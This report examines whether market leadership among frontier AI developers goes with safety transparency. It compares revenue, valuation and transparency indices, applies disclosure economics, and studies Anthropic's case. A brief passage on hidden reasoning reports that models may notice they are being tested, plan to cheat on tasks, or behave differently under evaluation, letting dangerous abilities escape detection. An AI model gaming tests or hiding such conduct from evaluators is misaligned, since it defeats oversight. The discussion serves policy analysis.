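# Whether Market Leadership Goes with Safety Transparency among Frontier AI Developers

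## What counts as market leadership and as safety transparency

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their competitors include Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX), the French company Mistral and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Outsiders have few ways to inspect the risks of these companies' models, so they depend on each developer to publish which dangerous abilities it tested for, what the tests found, what safeguards it added and what went wrong after release. How much developers publish varies from a good deal to almost nothing.

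Whether voluntary safety disclosure can last depends partly on how it relates to commercial success. If the two go together, companies may keep publishing without a law that requires it. If disclosure reduces sales, the companies that publish most will lose market share to those that publish least, and disclosure will probably decline wherever no regulator insists on it. There is some reason to think customers care about safety. In a survey that Willison (2024) quotes, 46% of organisations that changed models named security and safety as a motive, slightly more than named price, though "security" there may well mean the protection of the customer's own data.

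Before anyone can compare the two things, each needs a measure, and on both sides the choice of measure changes the result.

### Revenue, users and valuation

Market leadership means first place on a stated measure. The five common measures are revenue, share of business spending, number of users, valuation and model capability. In the autumn of 2026, no company led on all five.

Anthropic leads by revenue. It took in $17.0 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter, but that figure is less well sourced. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* and the Bloomberg account in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50%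 to US$10 billion* (2026), both attribute it to a person familiar with the matter, and the Bloomberg account adds that OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic's figure comes from a prospectus on file with the US securities regulator, where a false statement carries legal liability, while OpenAI gave its figure to investors on a call during a funding round. Both companies were selling shares at the time, so both had a strong incentive to report high revenue.

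OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. Both sell some of their output through cloud platforms, the computing services that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out, and the platform keeps a share of what the customer pays. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, explain that Anthropic books the customer's full payment as revenue, while OpenAI books only what it receives from the platform. Suppose a customer spends $100 on a model this way and the platform keeps a hypothetical $20. Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while OpenAI would report $80 of revenue. Each company would keep $80, but Anthropic's reported revenue would be 25% higher.

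Many comparisons use run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In late August, You and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion and cited reports that Anthropic's was $65 billion by the end of July. Multiplying the third-quarter figures by four gives similar results, about $40 billion for OpenAI and $68 billion for Anthropic, a lead of 70%. You and Bye say that a difference in accounting inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, so its lead would be smaller if both companies' revenue were counted the same way. They don't estimate how much smaller, and these figures are not enough to work it out, because the effect depends on how much each company sells through cloud platforms and how large a cut the platforms take.

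OpenAI leads by number of users. It disclosed 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese digest of American reporting. Nearly 100 million pay, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, says consumers and businesses now each bring in about half of its revenue. Because the great majority use ChatGPT for free, OpenAI can have the most users and still report less revenue than a rival that sells mostly to businesses.

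Valuation favours Anthropic again, at least since it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) gives the company's value at listing as $1.5 trillion. OpenAI was raising private money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having first hoped for $1.4 trillion. These valuations are uncertain. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97, or roughly $1.75 trillion for the whole company. The company's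 value therefore fell by about a quarter of a trillion dollars between the open and the close, about the same as the gap between the two companies at the listing price. Valuation is also nearly useless for placing Google or Meta, whose share prices mostly reflect advertising and other businesses that have little to do with selling access to a frontier model.

### Business spending and capability

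The published figures conflict most clearly on business spending, and two of the main surveys come from investors in one of the developers being compared.

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, holds a stake in Anthropic, and its page on the subject currently carries a banner congratulating Anthropic, as one of its partners, on its listing. The firm's newest annual survey, *2026* (2026), puts Anthropic well ahead. Andreessen Horowitz, also a venture capital firm, invests in OpenAI and discloses this near the top of its own survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), which calls OpenAI "the clear enterprise leader". The details below about Menlo's fieldwork come from another account of its survey, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), and the forecast shares in the Andreessen Horowitz chart come from The Decoder's article on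 that survey, *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

| | Menlo Ventures | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Investor in | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Published | 3 November 2026 | 30 January 2026 |
| Respondents | Nearly 400 US business decision-makers, 8 to 26 September 2026 | 100 senior executives at very large companies, each with revenue of at least $500 million |
| What the shares measure | Business spending on model APIs | Business spending on AI models |
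| Anthropic | 55% | 18% (forecast for 2026) |
| OpenAI | 31% | About 56%; 53% (forecast for 2026) |
| Google | 9% | 18% (forecast for 2026) |

An API, or application programming interface, is the metered channel through which a customer's software calls a model. Anthropic grew very fast in 2026, so the eight months between the two surveys explain part of their disagreement, but not all of it. Menlo's figures for 2025 already put Anthropic at 40% and OpenAI at 27%, shortly before Andreessen Horowitz put OpenAI at more than half.

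The rest probably comes from whom each firm asked and what it counted. API spending leaves out subscriptions to finished products such as ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues surveyed only very large companies and excluded AI coding startups, although they credit coding with a large part of Anthropic's gains. Menlo's mid-2025 survey was broader, covering 150 technical leaders at both AI startups and large enterprises, according to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025). Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their respondents were not a random sample and may over-represent companies that took up AI early. They checked their results against a panel of about 1,000 companies from the data firm Yipit, in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. That agrees with their own finding of 78% against 44%, but it counts customers regardless of how much each one spends.

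I see no sign that either firm made anything up. Each defined the market in a way that made its own share the largest, and outsiders can't tell how much of that was luck.

Menlo's series is still useful for showing the trend. Menlo estimated that OpenAI had 50% of the business market at the end of 2023. By the middle of 2025, according to Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI's share had fallen to 25% and Anthropic had 32%. Andreessen Horowitz, which has the opposite interest, also found Anthropic gaining faster than any other frontier laboratory, so the trend is probably real.

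Sources with no stake in either company do not settle which one leads, because they too measure different things. Ramp, a corporate payments company, can see what its customers buy. Its index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as an adopter if it pays for any AI product in the month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Anthropic moved ahead in Ramp's data in May 2026, with 41% against OpenAI's 39%, and still led in August, though OpenAI was catching up (Begeek, *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels*, 2026). Payment records are better evidence than survey answers, but Ramp's customers are not representative of US businesses, and a two-point lead among them is small.

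The technology news site VentureBeat asked companies in August 2026 which platform they mainly use to build AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Of the 162 that named one, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, 2026). A month later, VentureBeat found Google ahead, with 68% of enterprises using Google Cloud or Gemini for AI in production and 41% using OpenAI (*VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report*, 2026). The Google figure includes companies that rent Google's computers, whether or not they run Google's models on them.

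There is a fairly good case that Anthropic leads the market in dollars in late 2026, since its regulatory filing supports the same conclusion as Menlo's survey, subject to the accounting problem. The case is weak if leadership means having the most large companies rely on a supplier.

Capability is the last of the five measures and the hardest to pin down, because the leader depends on the test and sometimes changes from one week to the next. Menlo dates the take-off of AI agents to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models by early February. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and, 26 days later, a cheaper model that matched it on a test of software engineering. OpenAI published that result itself, and many such comparisons come from developers. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, argues that the most capable models earn most of the money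 and that no company's lead is permanent. If he is right, capability is better seen as one cause of the other measures than as an alternative to them. Capability also complicates any comparison with safety transparency, because a developer with a more capable model has a wider range of dangerous abilities to test for and so more to report.

### What safety transparency covers

Safety transparency is how much a developer publishes about its models' risks, tests, safeguards and incidents. It differs from safety, because a developer can write candidly about a model that behaved badly in testing or publish nothing about one that would have passed every test.

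Developers publish most of their safety information in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card, which some companies call a model card, comes out with a particular model and reports the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as help with building biological weapons, and what the company will do if it finds them. The system card gives some evidence of whether the company followed its framework for that model.

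A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to very little. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade companies' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published fuller frameworks, but criticizes these for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also finds that all of them except xAI weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. They made these changes in public documents, so they may have become more transparent in the same months that, in the institute's view, they became less committed to safety.

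Safety transparency is easily confused with other kinds of openness. Some developers release open weights, the trained parameters of a model, so that others can run it themselves. This helps outside researchers, who can test the model directly, but it doesn't reveal what the developer tested before release or what it found. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release open weights, and both score poorly on the broadest index of disclosure. Openness about training data is also separate from safety transparency, and it matters more to authors with a copyright claim than to someone who wants to know whether a model can hack into a power company.

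### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

That broad index is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), led by researchers at Stanford with colleagues at Princeton, MIT and Berkeley. The latest edition, the third, came out in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the method. The team writes 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. It then asks companies to submit reports on their own practices (in 2025 it contacted 23 and scored 13). If a company doesn't submit a report, the team gathers the public information itself, with some help from an AI agent whose findings the researchers check by hand. Two scorers mark each indicator yes or no, the company gets a chance to reply, and the total is a score out of 100.

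The indicators fall into three domains. "Upstream" covers what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. "Model" covers the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and the steps taken against those risks. "Downstream" covers release, usage rules and effects on society. Of the 34 upstream indicators, 20 are about training data and nine are about computing power and energy. Those 29 have at most an indirect bearing on safety. A developer that reports its tests for dangerous capabilities in detail but keeps its data secret can therefore score well below one that discloses its data sources but does little safety testing.

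The score also partly reflects a company's willingness to fill in a long form for academic researchers. Wan and colleagues find that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. According to the project's public page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. Anthropic was among those that did not submit one, so the researchers assembled its entry themselves.

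Comparisons between years also need care. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some companies did stop publishing information they had published before, but the index team also rewrote the indicators in 2025 and made several of them harder to meet, so nobody can say exactly how much of the fall came from each change. The team says openly that it wants to increase disclosure. One of its lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a role at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the scores were final before then.

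### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is newer and measures something different. The current edition is from July 2026 and uses evidence up to 3 June. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment and "existential safety", meaning preparation for a loss of control over very advanced systems. The institute's staff collect public material such as model cards and research papers, and survey each company to fill gaps, for instance on whistleblower protection or outside testing. Seven experts review the evidence and grade each company from A to F in each domain, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

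These grades measure safety practice, and disclosure is only one part of that. Reviewers marked Anthropic down for its military work, for example, which is unrelated to how much it publishes. Yet disclosure also affects the rest of the grade, because the panel can only credit what it can see. A company with excellent private safeguards and no public documents would get a poor grade. The institute gives "relatively strong transparency" as one reason for Anthropic's first place. If these grades rise with market share, it could be because leaders are safer, publish more, or have more staff to answer a survey.

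Another weakness is that the seven reviewers' individual grades are confidential. Without a published spread, a reader cannot tell whether a narrow gap between two companies reflects a real difference or disagreement within the panel. The reviewers are well qualified, but several have campaigned for stricter control of AI, and a panel with other priorities might give less weight to existential safety, a domain in which no company got better than a C-.

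The FMTI comes closer to measuring disclosure, which is what this report compares with market position, but it is a year old and many of its questions are about data. The AI Safety Index is more recent and covers only subjects that matter for safety, but it combines what companies do with what they publish. Only eight companies appear in both.

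## Why a company in competition publishes or withholds safety information

Frontier developers still decide most of what they publish about their models' risks, although some governments now require part of it. Economists have studied such choices since around 1980, mostly for simpler products such as salad dressing and health insurance. One of their first results was that companies should almost never withhold information.

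### Why silence can look like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller who can't lie but can say as little as he likes. In his example, the seller has a box that can hold 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many are inside, and he may put any true statement on the label, or none. If he promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If he leaves the label blank, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he prints the true number.

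Paul Milgrom published the same result in the same year, and economists call it unravelling. Suppose the safety quality of many firms is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and none of them publishes anything. Buyers assume that each firm is average, at 50, so every firm above 50 can gain by publishing. Once they do, the silent firms average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. This continues until every firm but the worst has published, so a law requiring disclosure would be unnecessary if disclosure really worked this way.

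Competition plays no part in this simple version. Grossman's seller is a monopolist, and the buyer's suspicion is enough to make him disclose. Jin points out in *Competition and disclosure incentives* the odd implication that a firm's decision to disclose should not depend on how many rivals it has or what they publish.

In practice, companies often withhold information about quality. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions that the argument needs, including that disclosure costs nothing, that quality has a single dimension, that sellers know their own quality and that buyers draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. They note that restaurants have not usually shown customers their hygiene reports until a regulation required it.

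### When disclosure costs something

A company usually loses something by publishing safety information, which may help rivals, give lawyers material for a claim, bring bad press or take up staff time. These losses together are its disclosure cost. Robert Verrecchia added this kind of cost to the theory of disclosure in 1983, and Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that, as a result, firms above some threshold of quality disclose and the rest stay silent.

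An example shows how the threshold moves. Safety quality again runs evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers give it a weight w, so a firm that proves a quality of q earns w × q from its safety. Disclosure costs c. If every firm below a threshold t is silent, the silent firms average t/2, and buyers pay each of them w × t/2. A firm exactly at the threshold earns the same either way:

wt − c = wt/2, which gives t = 2c/w.

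| Weight buyers give safety (w) | Disclosure cost (c) | Threshold (t) | Firms that disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | Those above 20 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 80 | Those above 80 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 100 | None |

In the last row, even a perfectly safe firm gains nothing by proving its safety. It would earn 20 and spend 10 on the proof, leaving the same 10 it would earn if it stayed silent and buyers assumed it was average.

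Silence is also much less informative here than in Grossman's market. When w is 0.25, the silent firms include some that score 79 and some that score zero, and a buyer can't tell them apart. An outsider can't safely conclude that a developer's models are dangerous just because it publishes little.

Smith also concludes that disclosure moves money from worse firms to better ones without changing the average price. With w at 1 and c at 10, the average firm takes in 50 whether or not anyone publishes, but four firms in five spend 10 on disclosure, so average profit falls to 42. A firm that did not yet know its own quality would therefore prefer to commit to never disclosing. The calculation assumes that safety information neither brings new customers into the market nor pushes firms to improve. Where that is roughly true, an industry could settle into withholding safety information, as long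 as no firm starts publishing it.

### What competition does to the threshold

Competition can raise both c and w. It raises c when rivals learn from a disclosure, because the company that publishes loses part of its lead. It raises w when buyers compare suppliers, because a better safety record can then win a contract. Suppose w is 0.5 and c is 10, so that the threshold is 40. If competition doubles only c, the threshold rises to 80. If it doubles only w, the threshold falls to 20. If it doubles both, the threshold stays at 40.

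Competition's effect on disclosure depends on what a company would reveal and to whom. Smith suggests asking whether good news for the firm is also good news for its competitors. A test result showing that one developer's model rarely helps with dangerous requests is bad news for the others, so the developer should want to publish it. The developer has more reason to withhold an explanation of how it achieved that result, since rivals can copy the method. System cards tend to contain both kinds of information.

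*Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) models an established firm with one possible new rival. The firm would like investors to know that business is good, but this news may also attract the rival. Smith explains that when entry is cheap or the market already looks promising, the rival will probably enter anyway, so the firm gains nothing by staying silent and discloses the news. When entry is expensive or the outlook is poor, the news might persuade the rival to enter, so the firm may withhold it. Entry into frontier AI is very expensive, which on this reasoning favours secrecy. But the paper is about commercial prospects, so its reasoning applies to safety information only where the two overlap, for instance where a safety report shows how capable an unreleased AI model is.

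Different assumptions can reverse the result. Darrough (1993) found that two competing firms would commit to sharing information in some cases but not in others, depending on whether they set prices or quantities and whether the information concerns demand or costs.

*Competition and Disclosure* (Board, 2009) shows that competition can prevent full disclosure even when disclosure is free. According to *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (Levin, Peck and Ye, 2009), Board's model has two firms that know each other's quality and buyers who don't. The better firm always discloses. If the other firm is nearly as good, it stays silent, because proof that the two products are almost the same would start a price war. It earns more by letting buyers think it is worse and selling at a low price to those who care less about quality. A developer whose safety record was almost as good as the leader's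 might stay silent for the same reason, but only if customers chose between the two on safety and price.

Levin and colleagues modeled a market in which disclosure is costly and buyers all value quality equally but differ in taste. They found that a cartel owning both products discloses more than two rivals do. They had expected that rivals might disclose more, since a rival doesn't care about the sales it takes from the other firm. But a cartel can raise both its prices after a disclosure and keeps the whole benefit, while a firm with a competitor can raise its price by less, and the customers it wins don't make up the difference. Guo and Zhao (2008), in *Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction*, also found that competing firms reveal less than a monopolist, and that when one discloses before the other, the first reveals less than it would if they disclosed at the same time.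 In contrast, Levin and colleagues cite work by Stivers in which more firms, or fiercer competition among them, increase disclosure.

Companies may also share an interest in withholding safety information. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm even if some brands were less harmful than others. A maker that advertised its cigarettes as less deadly would have reminded smokers that all cigarettes kill. Similarly, an AI developer that advertised its model as the least likely to help a terrorist would remind customers that any model might do so.

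### Evidence from other industries

Jin's study of American health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that restrict which doctors a patient may see, comes closest here to a direct test. From 1991 a non-profit body offered to inspect any HMO that applied and to publish the outcome, including refusals. The application fee was $10,000, and preparation cost another $20,000 to $90,000. By the end of 1998 only 36% of HMOs had applied, but they covered 69% of all HMO patients. The average applicant had about four times as many patients as the average HMO that did not apply.

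After adjusting for costs and demand, Jin found that each additional competitor was associated with a 10% lower likelihood that an HMO would apply for the first time. Markets with more HMOs were more likely to have at least one apply and got their first application earlier, but were less likely to have all of them apply. Jin attributes this to insurers using disclosure to stand apart from one another. Once one insurer in a crowded market had made inspection its selling point, the next had less to gain from doing the same. If AI developers behave similarly, strong competition should produce one or two companies known for openness and several others that don't try to match them.

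These are correlations, as Jin says, and some unmeasured feature of a city could both attract more insurers and discourage disclosure. The size difference may exist because large insurers could spread the fixed cost of disclosure over more patients, which would make disclosure a result of market success and not a cause of it. The same problem will come up with AI companies, since a developer with billions in revenue can easily pay for a long system card.

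*The impacts of product market competition on the quantity and quality* (Li, 2010) examined what companies voluntarily tell investors. Companies facing a greater threat from new entrants disclosed more, while those facing more competition from existing rivals disclosed less. Both relationships were weaker for industry leaders, which suggests that leaders have more freedom to follow their own policies. Li's evidence includes forecasts of profits and investment, which are very different from AI safety information such as the results of tests for bioweapons knowledge.

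Neither study observes disclosure costs directly. Researchers usually can't, so they often use industry structure as a proxy. *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* warns that this proxy is ambiguous, because disclosure costs in a market with few firms may be high or low, depending on whether those firms worry about newcomers or about each other.

### Hidden reasoning as a disclosure cost

The long chain of reasoning that many current AI models write out before they answer is an unusually clear example of information that is both useful for safety and valuable to rivals. It can sometimes reveal that a model has noticed it is being tested, or that it plans to cheat on a task, when the final answer shows no sign of either. Outside researchers very much want access to this text.

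Publishing a model's written reasoning can help competitors, who can use it for distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Written reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 samples produced with its reasoning model R1 to train much smaller models, which then became far better at mathematics. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning and withheld the full text. It named competitive advantage as one reason, along with user experience and its wish to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. OpenAI did not say how much each reason counted, but the commercial one would probably have been enough.

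This cost grows with success, because the reasoning of the best model is worth the most to copy. Suppose that in the earlier example w is 1, and disclosure costs the leading developer 30 and a weaker one 5. The leader would disclose only above a quality of 60, and the weaker developer above 10. A buyer who understood this would judge the leader less harshly for withholding information, but still wouldn't have the information. A gap in transparency between a leader and a challenger may therefore reflect what each has to lose and be no evidence of whose models are safer.

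*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers could publish about the models they use internally and how each disclosure might harm them. The share of computing power that goes to internal work could reveal research strategy. Describing how an internal model relates to the public ones could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. A statement that models work for long periods without supervision could draw criticism from the press and regulators, and details of safeguards could help someone get around them.

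Charnock and colleagues think developers can avoid most of these costs by publishing summaries, waiting a little before release, and giving sensitive details only to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality. For hidden reasoning, a developer could keep the text private and publish test results on how well it reflects what the model does. That lowers c considerably, but it also weakens the commercial reward, because customers see only the summary and have to trust the company or the auditor for the rest. Charnock and colleagues also admit that no arrangement fully protects a company whose practices look bad under examination.

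### Where the model fits AI badly

Grossman's argument works only if someone can check a claim cheaply after the sale. A diamond seller can guarantee a weight because anyone with a scale can test it, but a doctor who claims to be the best in the world at treating ulcers tells the patient almost nothing, because the patient can't check. Most claims about AI safety are closer to the doctor's. A developer may report that its model refused nearly all dangerous requests in an internal test, but outsiders often have neither the test nor the version of the model that was tested. Even the developer may not know how safe the model is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report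 on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend independent checks on safety claims, which would make the claims easier for outsiders to verify.

A second difficulty is that w measures only what customers will pay for. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, and most of them never bought anything from the developer. Customers may care about such harms, but they have less reason to pay to prevent them than to prevent a leak of their own data. Suppose that everyone affected by a model would together give its safety a weight of 1, while customers give it 0.2. In the table above, four firms in five would disclose at a weight of 1, but none would at 0.2, even if every buyer were well informed and rational.

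The simple theory fits AI developers least well in assuming that each firm knows its own quality. A developer has to run tests to find out, at some expense, and it can choose not to. Smith describes a 1985 model by Ronald Dye in which some firms have no information and can't prove that they have none. Firms with bad results can therefore keep quiet and pass for untested ones, and this is safer when more firms haven't tested. Suppose that quality again ranges from 0 to 100, disclosure is free, and half of all firms never ran a test. A firm that did run one will then withhold any score below about 41. If only one firm in ten skipped the test, the cut-off falls to about 24.

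Even Dye's model may be too optimistic about AI, because its buyers treat a silent firm with suspicion. In practice, a developer that tests thoroughly for bad behaviour and describes what it finds in a system card may get a week of alarming headlines, while a competitor that never tested has nothing to report and seems safe. If customers react to the headlines, the best commercial policy is not to test. Dranove and Jin describe the same danger in medicine, where a drug company that had to publish every finding on side effects might run fewer studies of them.

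### Four views of openness and market position

These arguments support four different expectations about frontier developers. A rank correlation can help compare them. It is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same companies agree.

A company may publish safety information because openness could win it customers. Charnock and colleagues argue that a developer that discloses more can earn more trust, because its statements create a record against which people can check its later conduct, though they have governments and the public in mind more than buyers. Bommasani and colleagues likewise expect transparency to help competition and public trust, but they are arguing for government policy, which would hardly be necessary if customers already rewarded openness enough. If openness does win customers, the companies that publish most should lead the market, with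 a rank correlation between disclosure and market position well above zero. They should also publish more before they gain customers, because the reverse order could equally mean that a rich company hired more people to write reports.

Others think competition makes companies less open. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, comes close to this view in an interview with Kulp for *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025), where he argues that even well-meaning companies have an incentive to release products before their competitors do and spend less time on safety. He is talking about safety work, not publication, but a company in a hurry can cut both. Jin's work on insurers and the model of Levin and colleagues give this view some economic support. If it is correct, companies across the industry should disclose less as competition grows, and those losing ground should cut disclosure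 the most. Companies that keep publishing should lose market share, which would make the correlation between market leadership and transparency negative.

Another possibility is that large firms have reason to avoid the bottom of a transparency ranking but gain nothing from reaching the top. A well-known company with business customers risks losing them if it looks reckless, but few customers will pay extra because its system card is excellent rather than good. Jin mentions research that found something like this in health insurance, where people responded to a plan's overall rating but not to the detailed measures behind it. The main reason to think the same may apply to AI is the FMTI team's finding that the large frontier companies cluster in the middle of its ranking. If so, the big developers should differ little in transparency, smaller or less commercial ones should be at both extremes,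 and the correlation between market leadership and transparency should be near zero.

The remaining view is that what a developer publishes depends more on its founders, lawyers and habits than on market pressure. Anyone who grades companies in public assumes some of this, since a bad grade can only help if the company is free to do better. Although Tegmark worries about competition, he told Kulp that four of the five American companies in his institute's index now answer its survey, and he credited Google with being more open about its whistleblower policy. Jin's data also fit this view. HMOs with the same parent company but different service areas tended to make similar decisions about inspection, with a correlation of up to 0.4, even though each faced its own local competitors. Like the previous view, this one predicts little or no correlation between market rank and openness, but it also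 predicts wide gaps between companies of similar size. A company's disclosure should then change when its leaders or policies change, and stay much the same when it gains or loses customers.

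## Anthropic: highest safety scores and highest reported revenue

Anthropic is the best example of a company whose openness about safety may have helped it sell. It has the top grade on the AI Safety Index and reports more revenue than OpenAI, its closest rival. It also began publishing safety information while it was still small, as one would expect if openness had helped it win customers.

### Openness came before revenue

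In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from an AI company. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic was already first on the AI Safety Index at the end of 2025, when OpenAI still had higher revenue.

| Date | Safety and disclosure | Business |
|---|---|---|
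| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first RSP | OpenAI has half of the business market at the end of the year, by Menlo's estimate |
| Mid-2025 | Anthropic has activated stronger safeguards against weapons misuse | Anthropic leads in business use, with 32% to OpenAI's 25% |
| December 2025 | Index score of 2.67, first place | OpenAI still has more revenue |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Anthropic's run-rate revenue is about $14 billion |
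| April 2026 | | Anthropic's reported run rate passes OpenAI's |
| Start of June 2026 | The index stops collecting evidence | Anthropic's run rate is $47 billion |
| July 2026 | Index score of 2.66, first place | Anthropic's run rate is $65 billion |

The run-rate figures for February and June come from a Particle News digest, *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. The April date is based on each company's own accounting, and Anthropic would have taken the lead later if the companies had counted revenue the same way.

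Anthropic started publishing before it grew rich, so wealth can't be why it started. But that order doesn't show that publishing made it rich. Founders who worried about AI could have insisted on openness and separately hired people who were good at building coding tools.

Anthropic's safety score hardly changed while the company was overtaking OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute gave it 2.67 in December 2025 and 2.66 in July 2026, on a scale that runs to 4.3. This doesn't rule out a link between safety transparency and market leadership, because if buyers preferred the most open supplier, Anthropic could keep gaining customers just by staying ahead of its competitors.

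Growth of that kind should be fairly steady, but Anthropic's was not. Epoch AI found some evidence that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about sevenfold a year since July 2025, and on that trend expected it to catch OpenAI in December 2026. Anthropic's run rate then rose from $14 billion to $47 billion between February and June, an annual pace of more than thirtyfold. In the third quarter, revenue grew by a little under half, an annual pace of between four- and fivefold. Comparing run rates with quarterly revenue explains some of the difference, but not most of it, and the company's openness changed far too little to explain such swings.

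The quality of its models explains them better. The spring surge came a few months after Opus 4.5, the model that Menlo credits with the take-off of AI agents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, attributes the slower third quarter mostly to users disliking several of Anthropic's new models while OpenAI's were impressive. This is his judgement rather than a measurement. One of the models he names, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, came out only in September and can't have affected much of the quarter.

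### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic issues a system card with a new model. Since February 2026 it has also been committed to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, each covering all its public models. A Risk Report explains what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what the safeguards are. It also estimates the overall risk and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. The report must include any model used only by Anthropic's staff that the company judges to pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier developer explained its decisions in such a structured way.

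The company also publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a "constitution" that describes how the models should behave. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that did at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result.

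Much of its record has this weakness. Williams and Freund point out that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has detailed rules for outside review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they see a nearly complete report, and their findings are made public. But Anthropic has to bring them in only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body charged with protecting the company's public mission, asks for a review, or if a model is "highly capable" and the public report has significant redactions. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

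Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing on the AI Safety Index, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. This category is the closest the index has to a transparency grade, but not all of its ten indicators concern disclosure. The indicators include whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, its stance on safety regulation, and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could therefore raise its grade somewhat by agreeing with the institute.

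Anthropic does much worse on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It did not submit its own report to the 2025 edition, and it scored at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs, so its total could not have exceeded 69 out of 100. Most of those 34 points have little to do with safety, but they show the limits of Anthropic's openness. A description of training data would help competitors, and perhaps copyright lawyers, much more than a list of the tests a model passed. As the theory of disclosure costs predicts, Anthropic publishes the most about subjects where disclosure is least likely to harm it.

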